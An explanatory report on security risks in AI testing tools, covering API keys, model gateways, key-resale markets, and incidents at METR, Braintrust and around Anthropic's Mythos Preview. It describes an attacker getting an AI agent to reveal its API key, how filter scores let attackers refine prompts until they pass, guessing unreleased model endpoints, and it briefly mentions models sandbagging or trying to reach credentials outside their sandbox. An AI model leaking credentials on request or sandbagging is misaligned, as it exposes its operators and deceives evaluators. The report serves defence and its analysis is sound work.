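# Security risks of application programming interfaces in AI testing and evaluation tools

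## How testing tools connect to AI models

An application programming interface (API) is a defined way for one program to send requests to another and receive answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers sell access to their language models through APIs, and the software that tests those models usually connects through them too. An evaluation harness is a program that sends test tasks to a model, collects its answers and scores them. A red-teaming tool generates adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model or its safeguards (the refusal training, filters and account checks that limit harmful use) fail.

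Both kinds of software run largely unattended and need a secret key. Anyone who steals a key can use computing time at its owner's expense, and some keys give access to models that the public cannot use. The requests contain test questions that lose their value once they leak, and the stored answers may include usable instructions for causing harm.

### One test item from start to finish

*Inspect*, an open-source testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, comes with a small dataset that tests whether a model can keep track of what people believe. In one item, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry while other people come and go, and the question is where she will look for it. The dataset pairs the question with a target answer, "pantry".

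The harness reads the item and passes it to a solver, Inspect's term for the code that turns a question into a final answer. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model and keeps the reply. Others add instructions or ask the model to criticise its first attempt, so one item can produce several requests.

Each request needs an API key, a secret string that authorises it and ties it to an account. In the basic Inspect set-up the researcher puts the key in an environment variable, a named value that programs started from the same session can read. That is convenient, and it also means that any add-on package the harness loads can read the key. The request then goes to an endpoint, the network address at which an API accepts a particular kind of request. A simplified request, with invented values, looks like this:

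```
POST /v1/responses
Authorization: Bearer EXAMPLE-KEY

{
  "model": "example-model",
  "input": "(story) Where will Hannah look for the sweater?",
  "max_output_tokens": 200
}
```

And the reply:

```
{
  "id": "resp_001",
  "model": "example-model",
  "status": "completed",
  "output": "She will look in the pantry.",
  "usage": { "input_tokens": 61, "output_tokens": 8 }
}
```

Providers use different field names, but most replies contain much the same information. The counts in these replies are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

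| Part | What it does | What it would give an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Path after POST | Selects the endpoint | A target to probe |
| Authorization | Carries the API key | Use of the account until the owner cancels the key |
| model | Names the model to run | Possibly the name of an unreleased model |
| input | Carries the test question | Confidential test material |
| max_output_tokens | Caps the length of the answer, and so its cost | Little |
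| id | Identifies the exchange in the provider's records | Little on its own |
| status | Shows whether the model finished or stopped early | Little |
| output | Carries the answer | Harmful content, or material for training a copy |
| usage | Counts tokens for billing | The scale of the testing |

A single researcher can send such requests straight to the provider. Larger teams often use a model gateway, a server that forwards requests to several providers and usually stores their keys. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, runs its tests through *Hawk*, a platform that runs Inspect on cloud servers and has a built-in gateway. According to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*, the harness sends the gateway a credential belonging to the test run. The gateway checks it, confirms that the user belongs to a group with permission to use the model, and forwards the request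 under the provider's own credentials. It also retries failed requests and logs the traffic.

This arrangement lets researchers work without holding a provider's key, but it concentrates the keys in one place. Middleman can hold keys for a dozen companies, with separate keys for high-priority traffic and for models that Anthropic has not yet released. A gateway administrator can replace any of them.

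Testing an agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, takes more exchanges than the sweater question, which the model answers in words. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute, the model must explore a computer system and find a hidden string, called a flag. The model replies with a command. The harness runs that command in a sandbox, an isolated environment for code or actions that a model produces, and sends the result back in the next request. This repeats until the model submits an answer. The model stays on the developer's servers throughout, and only its commands run on the evaluator's machines.

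The tool then scores the model's answers. A program can check for the flag by matching text. For the sweater item, Inspect's example uses a model as the judge because the answer is likely to come in full sentences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed red-teaming tools and found AI scorers in over half of those that could run tests. It found none with explicit infrastructure for human scoring.

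Using an AI model to score answers creates another copy of the test material, because the scoring model needs the question, the answer and guidance on what counts as correct. If a different company serves the scoring model, that company receives all of this material. METR therefore requires researchers to declare every extra model that their task or scoring code calls, so that Hawk can include it in its permission and sensitivity checks. Hawk cannot find these models itself when they are named in arbitrary task settings. The gateway can also record whether a route has zero data retention, meaning that the provider has committed not to store the content of requests and responses, but an administrator has to enter this by hand.

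Finally, the harness stores the transcript. By default, Inspect saves it to a folder on the researcher's machine. METR's *Architecture* describes a system that sends the log to cloud storage, and a separate process copies its contents into a searchable database. Copies of a confidential question can therefore exist in the original dataset, the provider's records, the judge's records, the log file and the database.

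### Three kinds of interface

The word "API" covers three different things in this pipeline, and a weakness in one need not expose the others.

The model API is the API that the harness calls. Attackers want its keys, which vary considerably in value. METR (2026) sorts its data and credentials into four classes of increasing sensitivity. The first contains published results, and the second contains keys and unpublished results for public models. The third contains keys for unreleased models, for models without production safeguards, and for hidden chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that developers often withhold. The fourth contains information such as model architectures, training methods, release dates and internal incidents. API keys don't give direct access to this information, but an evaluator may well hold it.

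Many testing tools also run their own server or dashboard, and an intruder who gets into it may be able to reach the results without obtaining a provider key. In METR's *Web Viewer*, a signed-in user can search transcripts, read the configuration behind each run, export results and launch new tests, within the account's permissions. Someone with a stolen login can therefore leak findings and use the evaluator's model access to run new jobs. Some runs pause until somebody approves a command the model has proposed, which users can also do from the dashboard. METR records each decision under the account that made it, but the record doesn't show whether a person or a program using the account responded. Hawk also issues temporary links for some downloads, and anyone who has a link can use it until it expires.

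The model under test can also call tools. Inspect's standard set includes code execution, text editing, web search, web browsing and computer control. These tools can give the model access to files, test systems, perhaps the answer itself, and some of the network. The model itself may try to get around the limits on this access. Hawk separates the sandbox from the runner, the process that conducts the test. The runner's environment contains secrets and can reach outside services, while the sandbox has limited network access. If commands in the sandbox could read the runner's environment, a model might obtain credentials while trying to solve a puzzle.

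### The software in use

CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming resources, of which 18 could send tests to a model directly and five only helped testers, for instance by writing prompts. It placed the testing tools on a range from ready-made benchmarks to general harnesses. Nvidia's garak is near the ready-made end and comes with attacks focused on prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a model ignore its instructions. Inspect is a general harness, for which testers supply their own data and code. Microsoft's PyRIT can use one AI system to attack another.

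Other tools serve different users. The lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, runs standard academic benchmarks. Promptfoo is popular with software teams that want to test prompts and finished applications. Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, combines benchmarks with red-teaming. Dioptra, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a test bed for measuring how well machine-learning models withstand attacks.

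Evaluators share much of this software. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect and now uses Inspect to build all its new evaluations. METR's platform is also built on Inspect. Shared code gets more scrutiny than a private script would, but one flaw can affect several organisations that hold sensitive access, as has already happened with other testing tools and gateways.

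### Who runs the tests, and with what access

Developers test their own models first and have the most access to them. Outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular add independent checks, often before release. Governments have set up institutes for the same purpose. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. The paper also reports that the institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

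Companies that build a product on a purchased model need to know whether the whole product resists attack. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open community of software-security specialists, advises them to send attacks to the product's own API, with its filters in place, rather than directly to the model. If the product reads documents or web pages, the guide adds, the company may need a dedicated testing API that feeds in hostile text by the same path. This API gives attackers another possible way in, so the company needs to secure it and shut it down when the test is over.

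Outside evaluators negotiate their terms of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access to make those negotiations clearer.

Access level 1 (AL1) lets the evaluator send queries and read outputs, but not see the model's internals. This is enough to estimate how much a model could help with a cyberattack. A refusal wouldn't show whether the model is able to help, so the evaluator queries a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse, or turns off the filters around the ordinary version. Both options count as AL1 in this scheme.

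Access level 2 (AL2) adds partial access to internals and the ability to fine-tune, meaning to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. An evaluator might fine-tune a model on a small set of dangerous examples to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. AL2 also includes log-probabilities. At each step a model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the log-probability is the logarithm of the probability computed from those scores. For a particular answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the evaluator can add them up:

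log P(answer) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

where every probability also depends on the prompt. Suppose a forbidden answer is three tokens long and each has a probability of 0.05. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.000125, or one in 8,000. Somebody who can only sample would need about 8,000 attempts to expect to see it once, whereas the sum gives the figure almost at once. This works only for wording fixed in advance, and only if the API reports scores for tokens that the model did not choose. The same numbers can help an outsider to work out details of the model's design, which is one reason developers ration them.

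Access level 3 (AL3) gives full access to a model's weights and internals. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and the internals include its activations, the values it computes while processing a prompt. Evaluators testing for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, can train a simple classifier on the activations to look for signs of concealed ability. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted this depth of access on a closed model. A developer can offer many of these functions through an API without handing over the weights, keeping the model on its own servers.

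The levels also cover information and time. Even AL1 includes at least 20 business days of access, yet Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues but place the raw chain of thought at AL2 instead of AL1. An agreement to provide "AL1 access" would therefore leave unclear whether the evaluator can see the model's unedited reasoning. The levels rank how far an evaluator can see into a model, not how much harm the access could cause. A stolen AL1 key for a helpful-only version could lead to more immediate harm than a set of log-probabilities from a public version.

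### How test traffic differs from ordinary use

Tests generate many requests, partly for statistical reasons. If a model succeeds half the time, 100 independent attempts give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing that to 0.5 takes 10,000 attempts. Asking 500 questions ten times each and having an AI judge each answer takes 10,000 requests. If every attempt is an agent run of 40 steps, the total passes 200,000. Ordinary request limits hinder testing at this scale, and Charnock and colleagues list them among the reasons testing through a normal commercial account can fail to give statistically significant results. Evaluators therefore ask for higher limits. Middleman's high-priority keys serve a related need by keeping urgent traffic on separate capacity.

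A red-teaming run may also consist almost entirely of jailbreak attempts, requests for dangerous instructions and efforts to extract private data. A provider that judged only by content would have trouble telling an evaluator from an attacker. If it exempts the evaluator's account from automatic blocking, it removes a check that would also have stopped a thief using the account's key.

API traffic is even noisier when testers have early access to a model. METR says its work with models before deployment had made its staff "very acclimated" to odd rate-limit and API errors, many of them spurious. The developer provided free usage on one of METR's accounts, so there was no bill to limit use, and METR had no way at the time to set a spending limit on the key. When an outsider began using that key in March 2026, the extra load did not stand out.

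## Stolen API keys and unauthorised queries

In March 2026, an outsider used METR's account with a copy of one API key, without breaking into the model developer's systems. This was possible because most model APIs accept a request from anyone who presents a valid key.

### Why a key is enough

A website can ask a person signing in for a password and then a second proof, such as a code from a phone. Nobody is at the keyboard to answer when an evaluation runs overnight, so many services let signed-in users create keys for programs. A program with such a key can start work without an interactive login, according to Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The provider looks up the account behind the key, checks its permissions and limits, runs the model and adds the tokens to the bill. In the sweater request, only the key identified the sender.

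In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, an article for the identity company Okta, Kirk (2026) recommends tying keys to a list of known internet addresses so that a copied key won't work from anywhere else. This is easy for an office with fixed addresses but harder for an evaluator who runs tests on temporary cloud machines.

According to Unit 42, many providers set no limit on tokens, to avoid interrupting customers' work, and bill at the end of a cycle. This gives a thief time to use a stolen key before the owner sees the charges. A thief who takes over a developer's whole account can also create more keys, remove billing limits and switch off usage alerts.

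### Where keys leak

Many leaks start with a key pasted into code. A researcher might put a key in a quick script and later publish the repository, whose history keeps the key even if a later edit removes it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, counted 1,275,105 secrets for AI services on public GitHub in 2025, up 81% from the year before, in its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. About 113,000 of them were DeepSeek keys. Government staff make the same mistake. Krebs on Security reported in July 2025 that an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency had leaked a key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

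GitGuardian's total is a count of strings its detectors flagged. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a threat analysis of keys in agent systems, notes that the company's previous annual count doesn't show whether the detected keys worked or whether anyone abused them. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about ten million websites and tested the keys they found by making harmless calls to the providers. Of 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, 181 worked. Most of the others appear to have been real keys that their owners had already cancelled.

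Demir and colleagues found 1,748 working keys across 14 services, which had been public for 12 months on average. Most were in JavaScript, the code that a site sends to every visitor's browser. One cause was misconfigured environment variables, which can lead a build tool to copy a value meant for the server into the public files. An evaluator who puts up a small results page could easily expose a key this way. After the researchers warned the owners, about half of the exposed keys disappeared within two weeks.

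AI coding assistants may be adding to the problem. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public changes on GitHub. The company cautions against blaming the tool alone, since developers decide what to publish. People who use an assistant may also be more likely to build software that needs an AI key.

Notebooks, documents that mix code with its output, save whatever the code prints, so a key printed during debugging stays in the file. Logs can also contain keys if the software records full request headers. Agents can also leak keys in the text they write. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found 572 strings that matched API-key patterns in posts and comments by 101 agents. The matches were not tested, so some may be fakes or placeholders.

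Malware collects API keys from personal machines. Kirk analysed data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which criminals released on Telegram in August 2026. The data contained thousands of valid session tokens, which keep a browser signed in, but only dozens of valid API keys. Unit 42 also describes poisoned software packages that copy credentials from each developer's environment and then spread through the code the developer releases.

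A breach of a hosting platform can expose many customers' keys at once. In June 2024 the model-hosting platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets users had stored for Spaces, its app-hosting service, and advised them to replace their keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* notes that this disclosure doesn't establish that the intruders took or used every secret.

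### The resale trade

A thief can use a stolen key directly or make money by selling access to other people. The seller loads a pool of keys into a relay, a server that customers reach with keys issued by the seller. For each request, the relay substitutes a key from the pool, forwards the prompt to the provider and deducts the price from the customer's balance. If the provider blocks one key, the relay can switch to another. In Chinese-language markets, these services are called "transfer stations".

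The relays use technology similar to that of the model gateways that evaluators run for themselves. Many run one-api or its offshoot new-api, open-source programs that Willison (2026) describes as legitimate products for spreading requests over several keys. Unit 42 has handled cases in which attackers connected a stolen key to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges approached $1 million before the victim contained the theft.

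Some sellers look for servers that need no key. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions on honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, set up for the company Pillar Security. The sessions took place between December 2025 and January 2026, at an average of 972 a day. Bots scanned the internet for exposed AI servers. About two to eight hours later, machines linked to a marketplace called silver.inc tried placeholder keys, listed the available models and checked the quality of their answers. The marketplace offered access to more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price.

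Other sellers charge even less. Kirk found discounts of 70 to 90% on standard subscriptions. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Cheap access can also come from free trials, unprotected customer-support bots and stolen credit cards, according to Willison's summary of an investigation by Matt Lenhard, so low prices don't prove that the keys are stolen. One service that Kirk studied, Poison Claude, collected $100 promotional credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A configuration error by its operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users.

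The free-access side of this trade is growing quickly. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbots and coding tools into APIs, 93% of them created in 2026. About a fifth of the routes they traced could select among or rotate accounts, which lets an operator combine several free allowances. Their definition excludes developer API keys, so the figures don't show how many keys thieves resell. None of these investigations gives the share of resold access that comes from theft.

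Cheap access through unofficial resellers can also make research less reliable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 resellers that bypass regional restrictions in use in the code behind 187 academic papers, and tested three of them in depth. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers with those of known models to estimate which one is running. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores also differed, in some cases reaching nearly twice the official value. A safety researcher who relied on such a service could publish findings about one model based on answers from another.

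The problem persists with newer models. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to the official APIs and to 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official APIs did. Relay operators can also read everything that passes through their services. Tom's Hardware reports that some sell customers' prompts and outputs as training data, which would include any confidential test questions.

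Stolen keys can also hide who is using them. Microsoft has alleged that a group it calls Storm-2139 used Azure keys stolen from US customers to generate images that the company's safety filters should have blocked. In such cases, the account records identify the customer, and Kirk warns that this makes the real culprit much harder to trace.

### How METR lost a key

METR published its account of the March theft on 31 August 2026. A researcher had been running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and directing them through a web dashboard. The dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI tool wrote it from the researcher's instructions. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data, but the server held a key for METR's general account with one developer, which gave access to public models.

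The researcher deliberately put the dashboard on the internet, behind a Google sign-in. Its code had a fail-open flaw, so a fault in the sign-in check let visitors in instead of shutting them out. METR does not describe the exact fault, but a typical one is code that skips the check when a setting is missing. The app gave no warning, and anyone could reach it for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker found the server through certificate transparency logs, which are public lists of the security certificates issued to websites. New sites appear in these logs quickly, and an attacker can search them for names that suggest AI agents. Once inside, the attacker told an agent to reveal its API key, and it did. The attacker also installed an SSH key, a credential for remote login, to get back into the server.

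Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in credits on publicly available models. METR has not identified the attacker or said what the requests were for, so a link to the resale trade is plausible but unproven.

METR gives three reasons for not noticing the unauthorised queries: its normal test traffic was noisy, the donated credits had no bill or spending limit, and its usage dashboard did not show all users the data on rate-limited requests, a possible clue.

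METR eventually realised that the extra use was not part of any evaluation, and traced it to the researcher's server. It cut off all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied its disk for analysis. It also replaced the credentials stored on the server, wiped the laptop and told the developer. METR found no compromise beyond the one key. Its security consultant, Calif, validated the findings and made its own assessment.

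METR then tightened its rules on putting its keys and data on personal machines and began to review any app a researcher wants to make public. It also reduced false alarms and added spending alerts to keys where it could. By the end of July, after a separate attack campaign in May, it had hired a security lead, made its credentials expire sooner and begun monitoring for unusual key use. The theft would have been more serious if the stolen key had worked for unreleased models, but it did not.

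### What a spending cap would have changed

A loss of $600,000 over 21 days averages about $28,600 a day. If the key had stopped working each day after $2,000 of use, the loss could not have exceeded 21 × $2,000 = $42,000, or 7% of the actual figure, even if nobody had noticed the theft for three weeks. The table shows the effect of other illustrative limits, assuming that the thief spends at a steady rate and nobody else uses the key.

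| Daily limit | Most that a thief could use in 21 days | Time to reach the limit each day |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $42,000 | 1.7 hours |
| $5,000 | $105,000 | 4.2 hours |
| $10,000 | $210,000 | 8.4 hours |
| $30,000 | about $600,000 | not reached |

A low daily limit also makes theft easier to notice, because the researchers' own jobs start to fail once the thief has used up the day's allowance. Those failures might have prompted someone to investigate on the first day, although METR's staff were used to errors. An alert alone doesn't stop spending. If one had gone off at $2,000 and METR had cancelled the key 24 hours later, the loss would have been about $30,600. It would have been far higher if no one had been watching over a weekend.

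The same limit can interrupt legitimate tests. An agent evaluation with 200,000 requests at an assumed two cents each costs $4,000, so a $2,000 limit would stop it halfway. If the harness runs the harder tasks last, the partial score will overstate the model's ability. Giving each large run its own budget and keeping everyday keys on a low limit would work better. The key on the researcher's dashboard could then have had a low limit without affecting METR's main evaluations.

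Paying customers usually have some spending limit even if they never set one, such as a prepaid balance, a card limit or a finance department that questions the invoice. Free credits remove these limits. Infosecurity Magazine points out that the $600,000 was the commercial value of the credits, not a direct loss to METR. The developer bore the computing cost, and the people best placed to notice the theft had no invoice to check. A developer that gives an evaluator free access could address this by capping the grant.

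### Why evaluators notice late

Large-scale misuse of a stolen key is hard for an ordinary customer to miss. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports the case of a three-person software team in Mexico whose key was misused in February 2026. The team usually spent $180 a month, or about $6 a day. The thief ran up about $41,000 a day, nearly 7,000 times as much, which almost any automatic check would have caught on the first day. The figures come from a post by one of the developers.

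An evaluator has no such steady baseline. A simple detector might raise an alarm when a day's spending is more than three standard deviations (a measure of how much spending normally varies) above the average. Suppose an evaluator spends $20,000 on an average day, with a standard deviation of $25,000 because large runs alternate with quiet days. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical of testing. The alarm would go off above $95,000. A thief who added $28,600 to an average day would bring the total to $48,600, which would look like a moderately busy day.

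Averaging over a longer period makes the theft easier to detect but delays detection. If the days were independent, the standard deviation of a seven-day average would be $25,000 ÷ √7, or about $9,400. Three times that is about $28,300, so the thief's extra $28,600 a day would barely exceed that threshold after a week. By then the thief would have used about $200,000. In practice, large runs last for days, so weekly averages vary more than this and detection would take longer.

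The source addresses of requests are more useful than their content for detecting a stolen key. Content may not help because an evaluator's own traffic looks like abuse, while someone writing software with resold access sends requests that look harmless. Unit 42 traced large numbers of malicious requests to machines running new-api, and a request from an unfamiliar network is worth checking whatever it contains.

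Because evaluators plan their tests, they can compare each day's use with the list of scheduled runs instead of with past spending. The comparison is simpler if all legitimate traffic goes through a gateway. Requests that a thief sends straight to the provider with a copied key do not appear in the gateway's log, so any use that appears only in the provider's records is suspect. This check no longer works once researchers keep keys outside the gateway for convenience, and those keys are also the most likely to leak.

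### The Braintrust breach

Companies use Braintrust's hosted platform to evaluate and monitor AI models. The platform stores customers' API keys for model providers so that it can call models for them, as gateways like LiteLLM also do. An intruder who breaches one such platform can therefore reach many organisations' accounts with those providers.

According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, Braintrust confirmed that attackers had gained unauthorised access to one of its AWS accounts, which probably gave them access to keys that customers used to reach AI models. Braintrust discovered the incident on 4 May 2026 after a report of suspicious behaviour, and emailed its customers the next day. It locked the account, replaced its own internal secrets and asked every customer to replace any organisation-wide provider keys stored on the platform.

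*Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) quotes a notice in which Braintrust said it had confirmed that the incident affected one customer. Three more customers had reported suspicious spikes in their AI usage. Braintrust was still investigating whether the intrusion had caused them, and had so far found no wider exposure. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there was "no evidence of a breach at this time", which is hard to reconcile with the unauthorised access described in the company's own notice.

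Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of Nudge Security, made a larger claim about the damage than Braintrust did. He told SecurityWeek that the potentially exposed keys probably belonged to firms such as Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox and Stripe. He was inferring who was at risk, and Braintrust did not confirm that attackers took or used those firms' keys. Blasco also called evaluation tools and gateways a "credential warehouse", which is fair however many firms were affected.

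Braintrust said in May that its investigation was continuing, and it does not appear to have published final findings since. How the intruders got in and how many keys they copied remain unknown, and customers had to act without that information. Deleting a key from Braintrust's settings would not have disabled an attacker's copy, so each customer also had to cancel the key with the model provider.

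## Access to unreleased models and models without safeguards

The thief who took METR's key used a lot of computing time, but only on publicly available models. Evaluators also hold keys to restricted models, such as one some weeks from release or a version with its safeguards switched off. Someone who steals one of these keys may gain abilities that the developer has decided not to sell.

### Why some tests need more than a public key

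Some tests have to happen before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can only use the commercial product can't find a dangerous ability until customers already have it. By then, it is too late to delay the launch or add a filter first. Anthropic similarly says its cybersecurity tests help it design suitable safeguards before it releases a model. But if an unreleased model is good at finding software flaws, an unauthorised user can look for them before most defenders have the same tool. Even a few answers could reveal how capable the model is, which would interest competitors and investors.

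Other tests require the safeguards to be off. Suppose, for illustration, that a model refuses 95 of every 100 requests for help with a cyberattack and gives a working answer to 60% of the requests it accepts. A test of the public version would record three working answers per 100 requests. If the refused requests are no harder than the others, the model's success rate without refusals is 60 in 100, and an attacker with a reliable jailbreak would get close to that rate. Evaluators are trying to measure the gap between these two rates. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute ran cyber tests on OpenAI's models with the cyber classifiers (filters that detect requests for help with hacking) disabled for this purpose. Someone who stole that access could get past these filters without a jailbreak.

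Evaluators who test the filters themselves may need to see how the filters respond. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK institute and its US counterpart several versions of their filters, with details such as classifier scores and known weaknesses. The scores would help an attacker a great deal, because they show whether each rewording brings a prompt closer to passing. With a public key, the attacker learns only whether the prompt got through. For example, if the filter blocks anything above 0.5 and successive rewordings score 0.92, 0.81 and 0.64, the attacker can tell that the changes are helping, though all three are still blocked. The wording that finally passes may also work against the public product, where the attacker needs only an ordinary key.

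A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge, is avoiding a dangerous subject or is underperforming on purpose, and the answer may look the same in each case. Charnock and colleagues say access to the model's full chain of thought helps to tell these apart. However, an outsider could use the same text to train a competing model, and it may contain harmful details that the model leaves out of its final answer.

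Fine-tuning lets evaluators estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model. Some developers sell fine-tuning to the public, but evaluators may need a version that accepts training examples the developer would normally reject. An unauthorised user with this access could train a model to stop refusing requests or make it better at a particular kind of attack. The altered model would stay on the developer's servers, where anyone with a suitable key could keep querying it. If the thief had access to another key on the same account, the developer would have to find and delete the altered model as well as cancel the stolen key.

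### How METR ranks these keys

Of METR's four classes, class 2 covers keys for public models, and class 3 covers keys for unreleased models, hidden reasoning and models without production safeguards. METR keeps an otherwise public model in class 2 when the provider has agreed to zero data retention, but moves it to class 3 if its safeguards are disabled or a government restricts access to it. This distinction makes sense for security because disabling safeguards changes what a thief can do with a stolen key, while zero data retention only changes what the provider stores.

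METR calls the scheme simplified and notes that some cases don't fit neatly, such as models that require identity checks and models with special settings for METR. Class 3 is also broad, covering both a key that shows a public model's hidden reasoning and a key to a helpful-only model. The published scheme doesn't mention fine-tuning. An evaluator with all these kinds of keys might reasonably want stricter rules for those that could cause physical or financial harm to other people.

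METR (2026) wrote in a February description of its confidentiality measures that only the researchers working on an evaluation can send prompts to an unreleased model or see its answers. They refer to each model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and keep their changes to the testing code in a private copy. Requests pass through a private network before they reach METR's gateway.

Attackers may be looking for this kind of access. In May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to reach frontier models. It saw them try stolen passwords, scan newly launched services and send phishing messages to staff. They used AI agents for much of their search for weaknesses. METR found no sign that they obtained a key or any private data.

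### The Mythos Preview incident

A month earlier, a group of outsiders had reportedly gained access to an unreleased model through a contractor. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first. The partners included Apple, Microsoft and Google, and about 40 other organisations also received access.

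On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. The story relied on one unnamed person and on documents that Bloomberg had seen. The group also supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

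Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces passages from Bloomberg's story that give the fullest description of the method. The group met in a Discord channel for finding information about unreleased models, and used bots to search sites such as GitHub for details developers had left exposed. One person had worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software. A data breach at the AI training company Mercor had revealed the format Anthropic had used for other models, and the group used that format to guess Mythos's location.

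The group said it avoided cybersecurity prompts and asked for things like simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. If so, a filter for dangerous requests would not have flagged these prompts. The unnamed person also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but Anthropic did not confirm this.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, still described the group's access as continuing. Five days later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (Cal-CSIC, 2026), a report from California's state cybersecurity centre, said that, according to Anthropic, the access had ended and there were no other access-control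 concerns. Anthropic does not appear to have published a fuller account since, so the exact fault remains unknown.

The reports disagree about the vendor. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes it as a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The Bloomberg passages say only that the person had done contract work evaluating the models for an unnamed company, which doesn't establish that evaluation was the company's main business. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* links the activity to an outside development platform, not to Anthropic's production API. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* reports that the users exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors with access for penetration testing (authorised attempts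 to break into a system).

Cal-CSIC, citing public reports, counts three unauthorised users, while Bloomberg reported a handful. Cal-CSIC also dates the preview to 14 April instead of 7 April. The disagreement over how the users gained access matters more than these differences because each version requires a different fix. A shared key would need to be replaced with individual accounts, but if a contractor misused a personal login, the developer would need to limit what that login can access. None of the reports describes a break-in at Anthropic itself.

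### Endpoints that are only hard to find

A server needs to check who sent a request and whether that person may use the requested model, so that guessing a model's address isn't enough to use it. If the reports are right, the contractor's credentials passed the identity check, and the permission check was either missing or too broad. A single permission may have covered every preview model the vendor could reach. According to The Next Web, the weakness lay in the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls.

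Model names that follow a predictable pattern are easy to guess. If an attacker knows a model's name from the announcement and has to guess only one of five labels and a date within the past 60 days, there are 300 combinations, which a program sending one request a second could try in five minutes. If the server returns "not permitted" for a real model and "not found" for an invented one, the attacker can also confirm that an unreleased model exists without being able to use it. Returning the same reply in both cases prevents this.

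A random model name of 16 letters and digits would be too hard to guess, with about 8 × 10²⁴ possibilities, but it could still leak because people don't treat model names as passwords. The name appears in every request, and often in configuration files, logs and code that someone later publishes. Everyone who has worked with the model knows it, and changing it would break their software. Web addresses are even harder to hide, because new sites appear in the public certificate lists that METR suspects its thief searched.

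Obscure names are still useful as an extra precaution. Because METR uses codenames, a leaked message about "playful-panda" does not immediately reveal which company is preparing a release. A leaked codename does little harm, because METR's gateway checks permission for each request.

### Access that continues after the test

Access often continues after an evaluation finishes, until somebody remembers to end it. Leaving the key active causes no errors, so the evaluator has no immediate reason to cancel it. The developer may not know that the work is over, or that the contractor who did it has moved to another job.

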